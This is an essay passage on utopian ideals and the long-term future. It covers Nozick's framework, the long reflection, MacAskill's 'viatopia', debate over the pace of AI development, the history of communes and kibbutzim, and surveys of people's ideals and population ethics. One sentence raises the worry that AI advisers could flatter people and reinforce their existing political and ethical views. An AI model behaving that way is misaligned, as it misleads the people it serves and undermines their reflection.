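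Climate change is a harder case for Popper. It is a concrete evil that nobody planned, but ending it means replacing most of the world's energy system within a few decades, through many reforms that work only in combination. He would probably want countries to try different methods and copy the ones that worked. But if the reforms are like trams and a car-free centre, each could look like a failure when tried alone.

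### Whether to steer for the island

Moorhouse and MacAskill open *No Easy Eutopia* with the image of sailing to a distant island. In an online discussion of their essays, a reader told Moorhouse that he preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. The reader agreed that the best futures are very hard to reach. But since the essays suggest that we will probably miss the island, he asked why we shouldn't focus on improving the ship so that it reliably moves into better waters.

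Moorhouse found part of this worry plausible, since the plan most likely to reach a great future might be a terrible one, such as concentrating power in a few hands and hoping that they use it well. He replied that nobody should simply maximise that chance, because asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value. He added that even the action with the highest expected value could be wrong to take if it were a long shot. He hoped that in practice maximising the chance of a great future and maximising expected value would recommend much the same things, since concentrated power looks bad for either.

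The reader then referred him to Gaus's Choice, in which the nearest peak and the highest one lie in opposite directions. Fussy views make this choice much starker. If the town with trams were worth 9,000 instead of 90, a chance of about one in 600 would be enough to justify giving up the wider roads, so a small error in estimating that chance could reverse the decision. Moorhouse's hope depends on the two directions usually being the same, and concentrated power is a good example of this, but only one.

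The stakes also depend on whether people can reverse a change. A town that widens its roads can narrow them again at some expense. If rival powers prevented a war by agreeing that whoever first settles a star system keeps it, the agreement would be a real improvement, but later generations might never be able to undo it.

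## Aiming at a good future without a blueprint

Gaus thought a society does better if it contains many groups with different ideals. Robert Nozick had already built a theory of utopia on a similar idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for one community to suit everyone, and that nobody knows enough to design the best community in advance. He wanted people to try many kinds of community and abandon the ones that don't work.

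### Nozick's utopia of utopias

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you imagine any world you like, with any people in it, and it comes into existence. But everyone in your world has the same power, so they can imagine other worlds and leave for them. If you make yourself king, your subjects will imagine a similar world without a king and move there. You can then imagine another world with better terms. A world is *stable* if none of its members would leave it for another world that could keep its own members.

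People in stable worlds get roughly what they contribute. Suppose ten people living together have 100 units of whatever they value, and without Anna the other nine would have 88. If Anna takes more than 12, the others would do better without her. If she takes only 5, another group that would also gain 12 by having her join can offer her 8, and both she and that group would be better off. Competition between groups pushes her share towards 12. A contribution can be anything other people value, so a funny neighbour may contribute as much as a good carpenter.

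Nozick thinks the nearest real equivalent to choosing among imaginary worlds is a framework in which anyone may found, join or leave a community, and nobody may force one on others. The communities can be as strict as their members will accept, and could include monasteries and communes without private property. He argues that this framework amounts to a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud and enforce contracts.

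Children are a problem for the framework because they don't choose where they are born. Nozick saw that they need to learn about other ways of life, and that their parents may have joined a community to keep them from learning about some of them. He didn't solve this. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, raises a more extreme possibility, that advanced AI could let states create members who never want to leave. Such a state would pass Nozick's test, so a community's stability is evidence that it is good for its members only if they could have come to want something else.

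Adults may be unable to leave either. Suppose life elsewhere would be worth 60 to someone, but she would lose 20 in friends and savings by moving. Her community can let her life there get worse, down to just over 40, without her leaving. She could lose far more by moving between stars, and her destination might have changed completely by the time she arrived.

A right to leave one community also doesn't guarantee entry to another. Rich communities could turn away people who would contribute little, and those people may have nowhere better to go. A community could tax its rich members to help the poor, but the rich could then move somewhere without the tax, even if they want the poor to get help. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill calls such help a *moral public good*. Suppose a million people each value an extra dollar for the poor as much as a thousandth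 of a cent for themselves. None of them will give a dollar away, but taxing them a dollar each would raise a million dollars for the poor, which is worth $10 to each taxpayer. They might all vote for the tax, yet each would do even better by avoiding it while the others paid. MacAskill doubts that better AI would remove this temptation, and he thinks this is a reason to have a government that can make people contribute.

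Some enforcer must also be strong enough to stop any community from trapping its members, and nobody can leave that enforcer's reach. Nozick gives this job to the minimal state. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the EA Forum, a suitable enforcer may be much harder to find once some communities have far more capable AI than others. The enforcer also has to decide what counts as trapping someone, such as whether a strict religious school traps a community's children or is part of its way of life.

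Even if the enforcer does its job, the variety might not last. Ramsahoye classifies the possible results by how open communities are and how well they pass on their cultures.

| | Closed communities | Open communities |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures last | Each community keeps its values, good or bad | Nozick's mixture of utopias |
| Cultures fade | Stagnation everywhere | One culture takes over |

On a fussy view, even the mixture in the top right corner could waste most of the available resources forever unless people move towards the better communities or those communities trade with the others. MacAskill's own version, the "morally exploratory world" of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), depends on free choice letting the best societies win out over time, which would remove most of the variety.

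### The long reflection

Nozick lets each community decide for itself when to act on its ideals. Toby Ord and MacAskill propose that humanity take time to work out what is good before pursuing it, in a period they call the *long reflection*. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks, then reflect, and only then set out to achieve its potential. Ordinary life and science would carry on during the reflection, but people would put off decisions they couldn't undo, such as what to do with other galaxies.

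On a linear view, waiting would lose little value. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies beyond our reach each year, so a thousand years of reflection would lose about 0.00002% of them. The risk of catastrophe during the wait matters much more. Even a 0.01% chance each year adds up to about a 9.5% chance over the thousand years, which is why Ord puts safety first. On views that give special weight to people alive now, waiting could be much worse, because those people might die before seeing the delayed benefits.

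Someone would also have to stop every group from acting early. Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021, partly because it seems to need a powerful world government. If that government could prevent anyone from settling space for a thousand years, it could probably also refuse to step down afterwards. Countries keep some agreements without a world government, but this one would fail if anyone broke it even once, since a single expedition might claim a large part of space.

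It is also unclear whether people's values would improve. In the interview, MacAskill says that reflection tends to come from dealing with other people, especially equals, so a single ruler would be less likely to reflect well. Believers might refuse to risk their faith by considering the alternatives. He now thinks the reflection need not take long, because advanced AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Less would then be lost by waiting, and the wait would be easier to enforce, but the result would depend more on the AI's character. He worries that AI advisers could flatter people and reinforce their existing political and ethical opinions.

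### Protopia and viatopia

The American writer Kevin Kelly uses the word *protopia* for a society that gets a little better each year without aiming at an ideal. Technology keeps creating new problems, but if it solves slightly more than it creates, the gains accumulate. A society that improves by 1% a year is more than seven times better off after 200 years. MacAskill groups protopia with Popper's piecemeal engineering and compares both to walking uphill from wherever one is.

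He proposes viatopia as an alternative to both protopia and utopianism. He compares this to being lost in the wilderness, where people may not know where they should end up but can climb to higher ground and look around. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of his January 2026 essay, defines a viatopia more precisely in a footnote, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. With the figures in his earlier example, an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, our own society scores only 0.08. The precise definition doesn't quite match the informal one, "on track for a near-best future", because a society certain to get a future worth exactly half the best would count as a viatopia although it would have no chance of a near-best future.

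MacAskill adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. *Societal primary goods* are things that would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill suggests the following:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
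- the ability to gain from trade
- very low risk of catastrophe

A society could have all of these and still make bad choices about its future, so MacAskill adds some conditions. Many futures should remain possible, and people should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win over time, and collective decisions should help people get what they value. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the whole list provisional. The long reflection is one form a viatopia could take, and he thinks Nozick's framework could be another.

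In the interview, Rob Wiblin asks whether viatopia is a vacuous idea, since it seems to amount to getting into a position from which good things will follow. MacAskill replies that it is a framework for organising other ideas, but that it still leads to different advice from utopianism or protopia. charbel raphael proposes combining the three approaches by trying out utopias on a small scale, setting aside a budget for solving urgent problems one by one, and sharing viatopia as a common aim.

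### Whether the waystation is neutral

Not everyone would want the societal primary goods. Laozi's villagers have labour-saving tools and don't use them, so more technology wouldn't help them. Others would object to the further conditions. Al-Farabi, for example, thought a city should follow a ruler who already knows what happiness is, so he would see little point in keeping other futures open. MacAskill's earlier description in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* was more openly liberal, since it included a society "where many different moral points of view can flourish".

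Defenders could answer that Laozi's villagers could still live as they like within a viatopia, whereas a blueprint for an industrial society might abolish their village. That gives the villagers a good reason to prefer viatopia to someone else's utopia, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks the whole world must follow one faith. Viatopia is therefore more neutral than any blueprint, but it still favours people who are unsure of their values or willing to live alongside others who disagree.

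One of Forethought's readers objects that people who can't agree on anything important won't agree on a viatopia either. Wiblin suggests that the founders of a new country may find it easier to agree on a procedure than on particular laws, and MacAskill gives the example of the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. He also uses the convention to explain how a society can be stable and keep its options open. The delegates fixed a procedure that allowed later generations to debate, experiment and improve the procedure itself. But they also protected a terrible wrong, the import of slaves, from any constitutional amendment until 1808.

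Some options must close for others to stay open. For example, a society that keeps the option of a permanent dictatorship risks losing all the rest. Waiting can close options too. In the Forethought post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, finm (2026) argues that some good agreements are possible only while people don't know what will happen, just as nobody can insure a house after it has burned down. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of ending up with all the world's power. Both may prefer to promise to share it, but once one has won, it has little reason to make that promise.

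Early deals could also commit people to terms they would later regret. The post therefore recommends limiting how much of their future resources people can stake and providing ways to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. In a comment, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people to interpret them later. This keeps more options open but requires each side to trust the interpreters.

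Choosing a waystation is also hard without any view of the destination. One of MacAskill's questions about viatopia is whether AI systems should have power, and people can't answer it without deciding how much human ways of life matter. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may not want humanity to have the wealth and technology to settle space.

MacAskill wants power to be widely distributed because he puts more hope in moral trade than in universal agreement, although many people who worry about existential risk would rather concentrate it. His preference depends on a forecast about how people will come to pursue the good. If he expected rulers to reliably discover what is good and act on it, he would have much less reason to oppose concentrated power.

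A commenter on the essay argued that well-regulated markets might be the best route to viatopia. Governments would prevent any one company from controlling superintelligence and tax activities that harm others. According to a standard theorem in economics, markets without such failures reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Another reader replied that this could still be true if one person had everything and eight billion were miserable. Under a different theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, but only after a suitable redistribution of wealth, so how good the outcome is may depend mostly on the redistribution. The commenter agreed that redistribution matters and suggested that existing taxes and transfers might be enough.

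They might be enough to share out wealth. But a government can't set the right tax on creating unhappy digital beings, or on claiming a galaxy forever, without deciding how bad these things are. Markets could be part of a viatopia, but people would still need to reflect on what is valuable.

### Faster AI or more time to coordinate

The same commenter noted that protopians and viatopians both want wealth, knowledge and safety, and asked for a case where they would act differently. MacAskill gave the example of deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for coordination.

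Suppose governments could delay advanced AI by five years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent half of those deaths, the delay would lead to 150 million more deaths. Suppose the delay would also cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people from 20% to 18%, which would save 160 million lives on average. A protopian who counts both effects would find the choice nearly even. If the delay cut the risk by only one percentage point, she should oppose it. MacAskill thinks protopians would tend to favour the clear benefits over the uncertain danger. But Popper's followers could favour delay because people can learn from a slow start and correct it, and could not correct a catastrophe that killed everyone.

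A utopian who is sure of her ideal would want her side to build advanced AI first, so she would favour speed if her side were ahead and delay if it were behind. Supporters of the long reflection would favour delay if it made the world safer, but not if the world were more dangerous without advanced AI. Nozick's framework lets a community refuse to use AI, but refusing won't protect its members from a catastrophe someone else causes. Nozick thought a state may ban activities that put others at serious risk if it compensates the people it stops, though he gave no precise rule for how much risk is too much.

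A viatopian can use the scale on which our society scores 0.08. Cutting the risk to 18% raises the score to 0.082. If the extra time also led to better decisions and raised the value of a surviving future from 10% to 11% of the best, the score would be about 0.09. Most of that gain comes from the higher value of a surviving future. On a linear view, the 150 million deaths hardly affect the score because the best feasible future is so vast. Some may find this disturbing, but MacAskill says he is discussing only what is best for the long-term future, and that other moral reasons matter too.

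Despite this, he opposes pausing the training of new AI models now. He told 80,000 Hours that less careful developers would catch up with the leading companies, and that computer chips would keep accumulating, so progress could be even faster once someone broke the pause. He would rather slow down when AI systems begin to automate AI research. An expert panel could announce that this point had arrived, and countries could then meet to decide what to do. His argument rests partly on his opinion that the leading companies are "surprisingly sensible". Someone who shares his aim but trusts those companies less could reasonably support a pause now.

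## What utopian communities achieved and why many failed

Since at least 1663, Americans have been founding voluntary communities of the kind Nozick had in mind, according to *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006). Scholars define an *intentional community* as a group of at least five adults, from more than one family, who have chosen to live together for a shared purpose. These communities show what happened when people tried to live by an ideal, but they are much harder to learn from than controlled experiments because their founders usually changed many things at once and their members chose to join.

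### One town, two communities

In 1825 Robert Owen, a Welsh-born manufacturer who had run a cotton mill with 500 workers at nineteen, bought a town in Indiana from the Harmony Society. The Society's members were German Protestants who owned everything in common, had given up sex and were waiting for Christ to return. In about ten years they had cleared thousands of acres and built houses, mills and workshops. Owen renamed the town New Harmony. He believed that people's surroundings form their characters, so a well-designed town should produce good people. His community was the first significant attempt at a purely secular one, according to Bureau of Public Secrets' *Communalism*.

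Owen invited anyone industrious and well-meaning, and some 900 people soon arrived. Too few of them were farmers or craftsmen, so they couldn't keep all the workshops running. Owen left after about two months and stayed away until the next January. In February 1826 the members adopted a constitution that gave everyone equal rights and made property common, although Owen still owned the land. The University of Texas at Austin's *Utopian Communities* describes how they also cut the marriage ceremony to a single sentence and raised children away from their parents. The members quarreled, split into separate groups and rewrote the rules several times. By the spring of 1827 the experiment was effectively over, and Owen had lost most of his fortune.

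His son Robert Dale Owen, who had lived there, remembered the members as a mixture of idealists, "lazy theorists" and a few swindlers. He concluded that paying everyone alike eventually drives out skilled and hardworking people. Josiah Warren, who also lived there, thought the pressure to agree had made people disagree more, and he went on to found communities based on individual ownership.

Unequal pay doesn't seem to have been enough, though. About 40 American communities followed Charles Fourier's ideas and divided their profits according to each member's investment, skill and labor. One lasted eighteen years, but most failed.

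The Harmony Society built another prosperous town in Pennsylvania and survived until 1905, so the quality of the land and buildings in Indiana can't explain why Owen's community collapsed so quickly. The two groups differed in religion, skills, leadership and how long their members had known one another, and with only two cases we can't tell which difference mattered.

### What the long-lived communities had in common

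In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communities from before the Civil War. She counted a community as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, and nine did. She wanted to know how they had kept their members committed, and Kanter's earlier paper, *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), sets out three kinds of commitment and the practices that support them:

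- **Staying:** members make sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol, and investments, such as handing over their property.
- **Belonging:** members renounce ties that compete with the group, including exclusive couples, and share work and rituals.
- **Obeying:** members confess their faults, give up marks of status and surrender decisions to the group or its leaders.

The long-lived communities generally used more of these practices. The Harmony Society used many of them, while New Harmony used few. Kanter also studied the communes of the 1960s. According to Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, communes whose members had joined mainly to get away from society tended to fall apart, while those that wanted to serve society chose their members more carefully and lasted longer.

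The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson pointed out that Kanter counted a community as celibate if it had been celibate at any time. A community that lasts a century has far more time to try celibacy than one that lasts two years, so some of the practices she recorded may be results of survival rather than causes. All nine long-lived communities were also religious. When the sociologist John Hall reanalyzed her data, he found that a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers were important in creating commitment.

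The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared religious and secular communes in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), using records of 200 nineteenth-century American communes. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes still existed, but only 6% of the secular ones. If the closure rate was constant, about 5% of the remaining religious communes and 13% of the remaining secular ones closed each year. Stephan and Stephan (1973) found a similar gap among 143 communities, and Bader and colleagues found a smaller one among modern communes.

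| Study | Communities | Survived for | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Stephan | 143, from 1776 to 1900 | 10 years | 63% | 17% |
| Sosis | 200, nineteenth century | 20 years | 39% | 6% |
| Bader and colleagues | 454, from 1995 to 2000 | 5 more years | 86% | 78% |

Religious communes may last longer because they ask more of their members. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) why burdensome demands can help. Suppose life in a commune is worth 10 to someone who intends to do her share and 6 to someone who intends to live off the others. The commune then makes everyone wear odd clothes and give up outside friends, which lowers the value of membership by 7 for each person. The first person still gains 3, and the second stays away. The demands produce nothing, but the hardworking members may be better off because everyone who joins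 does some work. *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* describes a laboratory game in which this works without shared beliefs. Players could join groups that paid them less on the money they kept for themselves. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, so the people who joined cooperated more.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, used data on 83 nineteenth-century communes to test the idea that costly requirements help communes last by keeping out free riders. The religious communes had more than twice as many costly requirements as the secular ones, and the stricter religious communes lasted longer. Among the secular communes, strictness made no difference. Keeping out free riders therefore can't be the whole explanation, because costly rules should deter them from secular communes too. Sosis suggests that members resent a sacrifice less when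 the rule seems sacred. Other scholars note that religious communes promise rewards in the next life, which members can't check, while members of a secular commune can see whether life is better there.

Bader and colleagues tried to separate religion's effect on commune survival from other causes. They traced 454 communes from a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. In a statistical model of the 233 with complete records, communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. Once these factors were included, religion no longer had a significant effect, and Bader and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had almost always been wrong about its role.

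That conclusion is too strong. Religious communes' odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of closing) were about 1.8 times those of other communes before adjustment and about 1.5 times after it, but with so few closures, the adjusted estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Adjusting for age could also hide part of the effect, since religious communes might be older because religion helped them last. Bader and colleagues left out 96 communes they couldn't trace. If all of those had closed, a third of the original list would have disappeared in five years, not the 19% they report.

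### Equal pay in the kibbutz

Young Jewish immigrants founded the first kibbutz in Palestine in 1910, and by the early 2000s about 120,000 people lived in some 268 kibbutzim. For most of that time, members owned almost nothing individually. The kibbutz housed and fed them, a manager received the same as a dishwasher, and anyone could leave. The kibbutzim were a much larger and longer test of equality than New Harmony, and Robert Dale Owen's theory implies that they should have collapsed.

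The economist Ran Abramitzky tried to explain how kibbutzim lasted despite sharing income equally, first in *The Limits of Equality* (2008) and then in his book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018). Equal sharing works as insurance. Young people who don't yet know how much they will earn may be glad to pool their incomes, but once they find out, the most able have a reason to leave. Communal property held them, because members who left had to give up their claim to it.

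Suppose a kibbutz has three equally large groups, who could earn 100, 70 and 40 elsewhere and produce the same amounts at home. Equal sharing gives everyone 70. If the communal property is worth another 35 a year to each member, the ablest get 105 and stay. If its value falls to 6, they get 76 and leave. The remaining members then produce 55 each on average, and even with more property per head, worth 9 each, the middle group gets 64 and leaves too. The kibbutz can prevent this by letting members keep part of what they produce. If they keep a share *s* and pool the rest, the ablest stay as long as

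$$100s + 70(1-s) + 6 \geq 100$$

which means they must keep at least 80%. The least able then get 52, still more than the 40 they could earn elsewhere. So a richer kibbutz can afford more equality.

Abramitzky tested this with Israeli census records and data on individual kibbutzim. Those who left tended to be more educated and skilled, and those who joined from outside had tended to earn less than other Israelis. But he found little sign of idleness. Members worked long hours, perhaps because they lived among the people who depended on them.

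Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation was high, so when the government brought inflation under control in 1985, the real cost of their debts jumped and living standards fell. More members left, and in the 1990s Israel's growing technology industry offered the most able members even better pay. From the late 1990s, many kibbutzim voted to pay members according to what their work was worth, with a tax to support those who earned little. By 2010, 188 of 262 kibbutzim had done so, according to a University of Haifa survey. The kibbutzim that had stayed wealthy were more likely to keep equal sharing, as Abramitzky's model predicts.

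This is better evidence than the survival of nineteenth-century communes, because Abramitzky could follow many communities with similar ideals through the same national shock. It isn't conclusive, because a kibbutz that borrowed carefully may also have been better at keeping its members loyal, and ideology was weakening everywhere at the same time. Abramitzky and the economist Victor Lavy later compared students whose kibbutzim moved away from equal pay in different years. Students whose kibbutz had changed earlier invested more in their schooling, which suggests that equal pay had weakened their reasons to study.

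The change was only partly a failure. Members kept a safety net and much of their common property, and the population, which had been shrinking, began to grow again, in part because the kibbutzim let newcomers build homes without becoming members.

### Communities that last and communities that are good

All these studies measure how long communities survived or how many members stayed. Kanter's cutoff would rank a miserable community that lasted 30 years above a happy one that lasted ten. *The Value of Community* (2017) questions whether length alone should define success. New Harmony attracted scientists and teachers who stayed after Owen's plan failed, and one of his sons ran a government geological survey of the Midwest from there.

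Kanter counted the Oneida Community in New York State, which lasted from 1848 to 1881, among the successful communities. Its members lived in comfort, and its women did more varied work than most American women of the time. The community also treated every adult man as married to every adult woman, and from 1869 a committee decided who could have children together. Older members introduced the young to sex. Much of what most people today would object to also held the community together.

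Schwartz looks at the Shakers and Oneida in *19th century American utopias as destratification experiments*. He finds that many of these communities made their members more equal for a while, but that what helped them do so often worked against their long-term survival.

Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, instead measured how well communities make decisions. They sent a survey to more than 1,400 existing communities and got usable answers from 215, mostly in North America. Someone from each community rated its decision-making on 13 points, such as whether it was fair and whether it left people out. The average score was 6.7 out of 10. Neither a community's age nor the number of demands it made on members predicted its score. Communities with no leader and equal power among members scored about 0.9 points higher than the others.

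Every question was about making decisions, so the survey shows that equal power goes with satisfaction about how a community is run, but it did not measure whether members are lonely or poor. A spokesperson may also describe the community too favorably. Rubin and colleagues cite another study in which members of such communities were among the happiest people researchers had surveyed. But unhappy members can leave, so a community could score well even if half its members had been miserable and left before the survey.

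Members of Dancing Rabbit Ecovillage in Missouri, founded in 1997, cut their electricity use, water use and trash to about a tenth of the American average, according to research that Rubin and colleagues cite. That is an impressive result for people who want to live well without using up the planet. But the residents moved there because they wanted to live that way, and they can buy tools and medical care from an economy that uses far more resources. Ecovillages also focus on particular problems. Tendai Chitewere's study of one in Ithaca, New York, found that its founders hadn't designed it to address racial or social inequality.

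Children in utopian communities did not choose to live there. In most kibbutzim, children once slept in communal houses, apart from their parents. In 1994 Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared 23 infants who slept this way with 25 from other kibbutzim who slept at home. About 48% of the infants in communal houses were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of those who slept at home. The study was small, but it suggests that communal sleeping harmed some children whose parents believed in it. The kibbutzim eventually gave it up, and many of the parents who wanted their children at home had grown up in the communal houses.

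The directories behind the modern studies also leave out the worst cases. As Bader and colleagues explain, a group may be listed only if it is nonviolent and lets its members leave. This excludes communities like Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in 1978, about a third of them children. Jones's followers had handed over their property, confessed their faults in public and moved to a remote jungle. Kanter's ways of building commitment include some form of all three. These practices can bind people to a cruel group as well as a kind one, so strong commitment is little evidence that a cause deserves it.

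### When nobody can leave

A civilization differs from all these communities because its members have nowhere else to go. In Abramitzky's model, this would make equality easier to maintain. The most able members in the example would have to accept 76, since nobody outside would offer them 100. Countries can already hold on to people to some extent, because emigrating is much harder than leaving a kibbutz. About three million people, many of them young and skilled, left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The wall kept workers in but also removed much of the pressure on the government to treat them well. People who can't leave may still work or study less, as the students did under equal pay.

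Communities also choose their members, and much of the evidence on commitment is about how they keep out unsuitable people. A civilization has to include people who reject its ideal. It could demand sacrifices from everyone, but this wouldn't screen out free riders if they had nowhere else to live.

Like Mondragon, these communities depend on an economy outside themselves, which a whole civilization couldn't do. Twin Oaks in Virginia, which admirers of Skinner's *Walden Two* founded in 1967, shares its income among about 90 adults, and has earned much of it by selling hammocks and tofu to other Americans. Kibbutzim got land from national institutions and protection from an army, and after they couldn't repay their debts in the 1980s, banks and the government wrote off a large part. State-scale schemes like Tanzania's resettlement come closer to testing a whole economy, but they also involve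 compulsion.

Perhaps the most useful evidence for the long term is about succession. The Shakers had nearly 4,000 members in 1850 and fewer than twelve when Encyclopedia.com's *Utopian Communities* was written. They were celibate, so they depended on converts and adopted children, and eventually too few joined. Oneida's members had children, but many of those children didn't share the faith of the founder, John Humphrey Noyes. Noyes fled to Canada in 1879 to avoid prosecution, his son was an agnostic, and younger members wanted ordinary marriages. In 1881 the members turned the community into a company, which became famous for silverware.

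The young people of Oneida escaped a committee that controlled whether they could have children by rejecting their founders' beliefs, though founders would call such a rejection a failure. A civilization that used AI to enforce its founders' constitution, or designed its children to share their parents' beliefs, might prevent this kind of rejection. It would then lose the main way in which the second and third generations of these communities corrected the mistakes of the first.

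## What people say they want from the future

Few people join a community to live by an ideal, as the members of Oneida and the kibbutzim did, so researchers have to ask everyone else what their ideals are.

### How much of a good thing

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people how much of various good things they would choose if nothing limited them. The first study surveyed 2,392 people in the United States, Chile, Peru, Russia, Australia, China, Hong Kong, India and Japan. They rated their ideal health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem from 0 (none) to 100 (maximum). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*, they mostly chose about 70 to 80. On average, they wanted to live to 90. When they imagined a pill that would keep them young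 forever, the median ideal lifespan rose only to 120. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but not exceptional.

In a second study, covering 27 countries, people in cultures the researchers call *holistic* again chose lower ideal levels for themselves. In these cultures, which the researchers say include China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, traditions such as Buddhism treat opposites as belonging together. Filipinos and Indonesians, whose cultures are collectivist but not holistic, answered more like everyone else, so collectivism probably doesn't explain the difference. Holistic and other cultures had similar ideals for society, such as equality of opportunity and national security. A newer study, described in PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, also found that the wish for as much happiness as possible varies between cultures. But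 most of its participants were university students, who may be more Westernized than their compatriots.

Someone who wants 75 out of 100 may think 75 is the best amount, just as a cook may think a soup is best with only a little salt. Many more participants chose the maximum for health than for happiness, which makes sense if they thought that a person at 100 for happiness couldn't grieve for a friend. An average doesn't show how people differ. If 40% of people answer 100 and the rest answer 60, the average is 76, even though nobody chose 76.

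The answers about lifespan are harder to explain, since the pill removes most of the usual reasons not to want to be very old. One explanation is that people fail to imagine much longer lives, as the title of Fight Aging!'s *A Failure of the Imagination when it comes to Human Longevity* (2018) suggests. Freethink's *Study finds exactly how long people want to live* describes a survey that fits this explanation. The 825 Norwegians surveyed, all over 60, typically wished to live to just over 91, about five years longer than a 70-year-old there can expect. If people add a few years to what seems normal, someone who expected to die at 65 would have asked for 70, and neither answer is much evidence of how long a life can stay good.

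Older Norwegians gave slightly higher answers than younger ones. Perhaps people want more time as they near death, but they are also unlikely to name an age they have already passed. The answers changed when the researchers asked about living with dementia, pain, loneliness or poverty. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports on a National Geographic survey of 1,000 US adults, who were more interested in ageing well, and perhaps more slowly, than in reversing ageing. Loneliness may help explain why people stop at 120 even with the pill, because anyone who imagines being the only one to take it will expect to outlive their children.

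None of this counts strongly against fussy views. A total utilitarian could want 120 years for herself and still think the future should contain as many happy lives as possible. To test her view, we need to ask people about populations.

### How many people, and how happy

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans. In one, participants compared two civilizations that differed only in size. Both would last for millions of years and had several Earth-like planets and no overcrowding. Participants rated which they would prefer to come into existence from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. Everyone compared civilizations where each life was exactly neutral, and about half also compared civilizations full of "bliss and joy".

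| People alive at any time | Happy lives | Neutral lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 |

On the total view, the larger happy civilization is ten times better in every row, and size makes no difference when lives are neutral. Yet participants slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, and their answers fell in nearly the same way for neutral lives as size increased. They seem to have thought mainly about how big a civilization should be, and much less about how much happiness it would contain. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilization, participants gave a median answer of 1.5 million. Common-sense utopia has about 67,000 times as many people.

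Some participants' answers may not reflect how many people they wanted to exist in total. Several wrote that they worried about crowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. The instructions also left open whether other humans lived elsewhere, so 1.5 million could be someone's ideal size for one society among many.

In another experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale (+100) with a larger, less happy population. The researchers told some of them to answer quickly and others to think hard. On the response scale, 7 meant that the larger population was definitely better.

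| Larger population | Its total happiness, compared with 1,000 people at +100 | Quick answers | Considered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People would accept a small loss of average happiness for a larger population, but not a large loss. Once the average had fallen to +50, making the population 10,000 times larger hardly changed their answers. That could be a considered view, since a variable-value view in which the value of adding people levels off early would give the same answers. Or a billion people may not feel very different from a million. Bad arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. In a similar experiment, only 47% of participants saw that 4,000 people at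 +60 and 6,000 at +40 have the same total happiness, but those who did all the sums correctly showed the same preference for the smaller, happier population.

Thinking hard moved people towards the total view. This is some evidence that their first reactions were mistakes, but the instructions also told them not to follow their first gut reaction "blindly", which may have hinted that it was wrong.

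Some of the answers contradict each other. Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a world of 1,000 people in extreme misery (−100) with a world containing the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were almost as miserable (−90). Participants tended to prefer the larger world, where average misery is slightly lower. But when asked directly, they mostly said that adding unhappy people would be bad, even if those people were less unhappy than average.

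### How much suffering is too much

The same researchers asked what share of a world's people would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 75% when the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured. It was about 62% when both feelings were mild and equally strong, although the most common answer was then 51%.

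These answers fit badly with the joint view, the main easygoing view, under which a civilization with 60% of its stars flourishing and 40% full of misery is nearly perfect. Even by the average participant's 62% standard, that civilization would be slightly worse than nothing. Defenders of the joint view could give suffering more weight, but then such a future might count as terrible.

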